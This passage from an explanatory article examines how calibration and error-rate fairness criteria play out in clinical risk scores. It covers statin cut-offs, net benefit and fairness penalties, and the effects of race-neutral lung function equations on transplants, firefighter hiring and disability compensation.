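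They also give an invented example of how miscalibration changes a cut-off. A score of 7.5% corresponds to an actual risk of 10% in group 1 and 6% in group 2, so a hospital that treats everyone with a score above 7.5% is treating people in group 1 only if their risk is above 10%, but people in group 2 if their risk is above 6%.

If the errors are proportional at nearby scores, a patient in group 1 with a true risk of 9% has a score of 6.75% and gets no statin. A patient in group 2 with a true risk of 6.5% has a score of 8.1% and gets one. To treat both groups at a true risk of 7.5%, the hospital would need a score cut-off of 5.6% for group 1 and 9.4% for group 2.

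### Equal error rates can move the cut-off

Foryciarz and colleagues tested this on data from 25,619 Americans in six cohort studies, divided into Black women, Black men, other women and other men. They trained an ordinary model that used race and sex, then recalibrated it separately for each group. They also trained a model with a penalty for unequal true and false positive rates at the two cut-offs, which pushes it towards separation. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation across the four groups.

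| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Spread, in points | Actual risk at a score of 20% | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 0.4 | 19.4% | 1.6 |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | below 0.4 | 20.0% | 3.8 |
| Penalized for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 1.1 | 43.6% | 3.9 |

The penalized model ranked patients almost as well as the ordinary one (AUC 0.822 against 0.827). But doctors who applied the guidelines to its scores would have considered statins at a risk of about 4%, and high-intensity statins only at about 44%.

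Recalibration corrected the miscalibration at the lower cut-off but nearly doubled the spread in false negative rates between groups, from 2.0 to 3.8 points. Someone who checked only error rates would have judged the better-calibrated model less fair. At the higher cut-off, recalibration made the groups less alike. Foryciarz and colleagues suspect that a lack of data caused this, which is plausible because they recalibrated on a tenth of the sample, with only about two dozen events among Black men.

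Good overall calibration didn't guarantee equal treatment either. A revised version of the older Pooled Cohort Equations had no measurable overall error at a score of 7.5%, but the spread between groups at that score was 1.8 points, more than four times the ordinary model's.

### Net benefit

To compare models by the decisions they lead to, researchers often use net benefit:

$$\text{NB} = \text{TPR}\cdot p \;-\; \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

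Here p is the group's base rate, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. The first term counts treated patients who would have had the event. The second subtracts treated patients who wouldn't have had it, weighted according to t. When t is 12%, treating one patient who would have had the event justifies treating about seven who wouldn't.

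The race-blind blood pressure score from earlier sections shows when a failure of sufficiency matters. Patients who score 7.5% have a true risk of 5% in group 1 and 10% in group 2, and those who score 15% have a true risk of 10% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Worth treating above | Group 1, race-blind | Group 1, with race | Group 2, race-blind | Group 2, with race |
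|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 41.2 | 41.2 | 113.4 | 113.4 |
| 8% | 8.7 | 8.7 | 52.2 | 65.2 |
| 12% | −9.1 | 0 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a treatment threshold of 3%, both models select everyone for treatment, and at 25% they select nobody, so the miscalibration does no harm at either threshold. At 8%, the race-blind model leaves out 600 patients in group 2 who should be treated. At 12%, it selects 400 patients in group 1 who should not be treated, and the group would be better off if nobody in it were treated.

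*Investigating real world consequences of biases in commonly used clinical calculators* examined three scores, for liver disease, stroke risk and blood clots in the lung. The liver score performed worse for women and White patients, the stroke score for men, and the clot score for Black patients. How much these gaps affected patients' health depended on how patients' scores were distributed around the treatment thresholds.

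### Do fairness penalties help anyone?

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues measured net benefit in a much larger study of cardiovascular risk, using insurance records of 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75. They compared a single baseline model, trained in the ordinary way on everybody, with separate models for each group and with models penalized for differences in accuracy or error rates between groups. They also tested models trained to perform as well as possible for the worst-served group.

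A few of these methods gave some groups slightly more net benefit than the ordinary model, but none consistently did so for every group at the 7.5% or 20% cut-off. Once the researchers adjusted each model's cut-offs for its miscalibration, no alternative did better than the ordinary model for any group. The gains had come from better calibration at the cut-off, which a simpler correction could also achieve.

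A small penalty for unequal error rates improved calibration, because the ordinary model overestimated risk in every group. A large penalty pulled everyone's predicted risk towards the average and clearly reduced net benefit in every group. Adjusting the cut-offs recovered most of the loss but left the error rates unequal.

This is good evidence against penalizing a model by default, but the results rely heavily on statistical weighting, because about 82% of patients left the database, started a statin or died before ten years had passed, without a recorded event. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues also assume that the records are equally accurate in every group and that there is enough treatment for everyone who should get it.

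Work since 2022 is broadly compatible with the result but tests it only indirectly. Lett and colleagues (2025) reduced missed emergency admissions with a fairness correction, but their method, multicalibration, works by improving calibration. In the 2023 colorectal cancer study described earlier, better calibration for Black patients came with slightly lower net benefit. A 2026 review of cardiovascular models, *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction*, argues that publishing more models with a high AUC has limited value, and recommends that researchers recalibrate models across populations and test the decisions doctors make with them.

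### When there isn't enough treatment

Sufficiency is a weaker guide when a hospital can't treat everyone who would benefit. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 12%, then under the three-level score, with risks of 5%, 15% and 40%, 400 of the 1,000 patients in group 1 and 700 of the 1,000 in group 2 would benefit. If the hospital has only 400 places and gives them to the patients at highest risk, it treats 100 from group 1 and 300 from group 2. It turns away 75% of the patients in group 1 who would benefit, compared with 57% in group 2, even though the score satisfies sufficiency.

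Choosing the patients at highest risk still prevents the most events if treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. Whether that justifies the unequal shares is an ethical question, and Pfohl, Xu and colleagues think patients and others affected should help answer it.

Lung transplants are the clearest case of this problem because each organ goes to one person. The case for sufficiency is strong here, since two candidates with the same priority score should have the same need and the same prospect of benefit. But a candidate's rank also depends on everyone else's score, so changing a lung function equation can change the rank of people whose own scores stay the same.

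### What changes when lung function equations drop race

Diao and colleagues (2024) estimated the effects of switching from the race-specific GLI-2012 equations to the race-neutral GLI-Global. They used five datasets with 369,077 participants, including two rounds of the NHANES survey, the UK Biobank and the US lung transplant register. They projected most of the results to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete a good breathing test.

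The switch could change whether or how doctors classify impaired breathing in 12.5 million people. It could also change medical impairment ratings for 8.16 million people, eligibility for firefighting jobs for 2.28 million, the severity grade of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for 2.05 million, and disability payments for 413,000 veterans. The direction of these changes depends largely on race.

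| Classification or payment | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments, per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

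Among veterans, about 216,000 Black recipients would gain an average of roughly $5,100 a year, and 150,000 White recipients would lose an average of roughly $3,500. The confidence intervals for the totals are wide: $0.58 to $1.61 billion for the gain and $0.13 to $0.92 billion for the loss. The firefighting figures cover adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters, so the relative changes are more informative than the totals. Disqualifications nearly doubled among Black adults and fell by about a quarter among White adults.

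On the 2020 transplant waiting list, 1,243 of 1,399 candidates would have changed position, 611 of them only because others moved. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up an average of 21 places, shortening their wait by about four days. One Black woman would have moved up 150 places and waited 4.6 weeks less. The American priority score no longer uses this breathing test, though lung function still affects who gets onto the list.

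Despite these changes, the two equations predicted outcomes about equally well. Differences in the C statistic ranged from −0.008 to 0.011 for outcomes that included breathlessness, hospital admission and death. For death from any cause within ten years, the C statistic was 0.620 with either equation. But the C statistic averages over every possible cut-off, and an employer or a compensation board uses only one or two. At the usual limit of normal, the race-neutral equation flags more Black people who have or will develop a health problem, and also more who don't and won't. It flags fewer White and Hispanic people in both groups.

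*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) found a similar shift in diagnoses among 8,431 patients tested at one hospital. The share of Black patients diagnosed with restricted lungs rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, while the share of White patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%.

### The same number can help or harm

A low score helps a patient qualify for treatment or compensation, but it can count against someone who wants a job or an operation. Baugh, Adegunsoye and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Race-Neutral System of Pulmonary Function Test Results Interpretation*, illustrate this with four hypothetical Black firefighters whose FEV1 is close to a cut-off.

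| Case | Race-specific result | Race-neutral result | Cut-off | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant, 22 | 77% of predicted | 69% of predicted | 70% | Job offer put on hold |
| Firefighter with a cough, 50 | z-score −1.37 | z-score −1.79 | −1.64 | Further tests, which find a treatable disease |
| Breathless firefighter, 60 | 84% of predicted | 78% of predicted | 80% | Qualifies for disability compensation |
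| Lung cancer patient, 62 | 31% of predicted after surgery | 29% of predicted after surgery | 30% | Extra testing before surgery |

Changing the equation lowers each man's result by two to eight percentage points, or by about 0.4 on the z-score scale, but his lungs stay the same. Whether he welcomes the lower result depends on what a result below the cut-off leads to. In the first and last cases, an exercise test clears the man for the job or the operation, but Baugh and colleagues invented those outcomes. Someone without access to a lung specialist might lose the job offer.

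Some evidence supports the worry about surgery. In HCPLive's *Race-Neutral Spirometry Gains Support as Standard Practice, With Nicole Ramsey, MD, PhD* (2026), Ramsey describes an experiment in which surgeons were less likely to recommend removing part of a hypothetical patient's lung when they saw race-neutral lung function values. Ramsey calls this a counterargument to race-neutral equations, but adds that such patients might do badly after surgery.

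For surgery, sufficiency would mean that patients with the same score have the same risk of death or complications after the operation, regardless of race. Survival in the general population doesn't test that. Even a score that met this criterion wouldn't be enough to choose who gets an operation, because a surgeon needs to compare outcomes with and without it. If a low score means an 8% risk of dying from surgery instead of 3%, surgery could still be much the better choice for a patient whose cancer has a 70% chance of killing them within five years without it.

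### Fitness for work

An employer who tests applicants' lungs wants to know whether they can do the job safely. For this decision, sufficiency means that applicants with the same score are equally likely to be able to do it safely, whatever their race.

A 1974 study by Rossiter and Weill comes close to testing this. Among 244 men exposed to asbestos, they found no evidence that Black and White workers needed different breathing capacity to reach the same level of exertion. That favours a race-neutral standard for work, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, point out that the same study became highly influential in promoting race adjustment, because it also found smaller average lung volumes in healthy Black men.

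There is also a case for separation. An applicant who could do the job has reason to object if equally able applicants from another group pass more often. If the share of able applicants differs between groups, no imperfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. The case for independence is weaker, because equal pass rates help nobody if some of those who pass run out of air in a burning building. But that argument holds only if the test predicts who will. Baugh and colleagues know of no systematic data on whether, or how much, reduced lung function affects firefighters' work. Without such data, an employer has little to justify the harm of turning away twice as many Black applicants.

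A direct test of the work, such as a firefighting simulation, would ease the conflict between sufficiency and separation. The more accurately a test identifies who can do the job, the closer it can come to satisfying both.

### Compensation

The right comparison for disability payments depends on what the payment is for. Suppose two men of the same age and height, one Black and one White, would have FEV1s of 3.1 and 3.7 litres if healthy, but each has lost a fifth of that to dust at work, leaving 2.48 and 2.96 litres. The race-specific equation puts both at 80% of predicted. A race-neutral equation that predicts 3.47 litres for both puts the Black man at 71% and the White man at 85%. Under the US veterans' scheme, which starts paying at 80%, both men would qualify with the race-specific equation, but only the Black man would qualify with the race-neutral one.

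If the payment depends on remaining capacity to work, the race-neutral result is more relevant, because the Black man has less lung function left. If it depends on the share of lung function lost to dust, the race-specific result is right here only because 3.1 litres was this man's healthy value. If childhood pollution had already reduced it from 3.4 litres, the equation would treat the earlier damage as normal. Comparing his current lung function with a breathing test from before he started work would measure the loss from dust without a reference equation.

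In the 1990s, Black workers at an Owens Corning asbestos plant in Baltimore tried to join a lawsuit over damage to their lungs. The company argued that they didn't meet the race-specific criteria for impairment, under which Black workers had to have a lower lung volume than White workers to count as impaired. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

### Proposals for occupational testing

Most American states use the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment* to assess workers' claims. Khazanchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the latest edition still recommended race-based equations. The guide's editors had accepted a proposal from three of these researchers in July 2024 to switch to GLI-Global, but the change was waiting for the next update. Several federal programmes also still required race-based equations. Mass General Brigham has dropped race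 from its own lung tests, according to its *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*.

Khazanchi and colleagues think a new equation isn't enough, because the evidence that breathing tests measure disability is weak. They want assessors to rely less on cut-offs and more on a worker's symptoms, overall function, need for extra oxygen and serious respiratory episodes. Treating lung function as a continuous quantity would also stop a tiny difference from moving someone into another payment class. They ask research funders for large, diverse datasets that relate test results to what people can do.

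They also propose inviting workers disadvantaged by race-based equations to apply for a new rating. The precedent is kidney transplantation, where hospitals had to restore waiting time that Black patients had lost because of a race-based equation. They suggest a transition period for workers who would lose money under the new equations, during which assessors would still accept the old ones.

They overstate the evidence that race-neutral equations better predict symptoms and hospital admissions. In the study by Diao and colleagues, these equations improved the C statistic by only 0.011 for admissions and not at all for breathlessness on exertion. Their criticism of breathing tests also applies to both race-based and race-neutral equations. If lung volume is a poor measure of disability, a race-neutral rating isn't necessarily accurate either.

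Ramsey's 2026 suggestions covered lung testing more broadly. She called for risk calculators that account for what people have been exposed to, and for more research into other predictors. She also warned that many older machines can't easily run the new equations, and that life insurers' algorithms may respond differently to race-neutral results.

### One measurement, several uses

Using race-neutral equations for treatment and race-specific ones for hiring could help Black patients get care without losing jobs. But an employer could then hire a man as healthy under one equation and face an impairment claim from him under the other, with no change in his lungs. Both sides would also have an incentive to argue for whichever equation suited them, as Owens Corning did.

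A better arrangement is to keep one race-neutral measurement and relate it separately to the outcome that matters for each decision. A surgeon would see the risk of complications at a given volume, and a fire department would see the chance of completing a set of tasks with breathing equipment. Each use could then have its own cut-off, and researchers could test sufficiency for each outcome. When the score falls near a cut-off, the surgeon or employer would learn more from an exercise test than from either equation.
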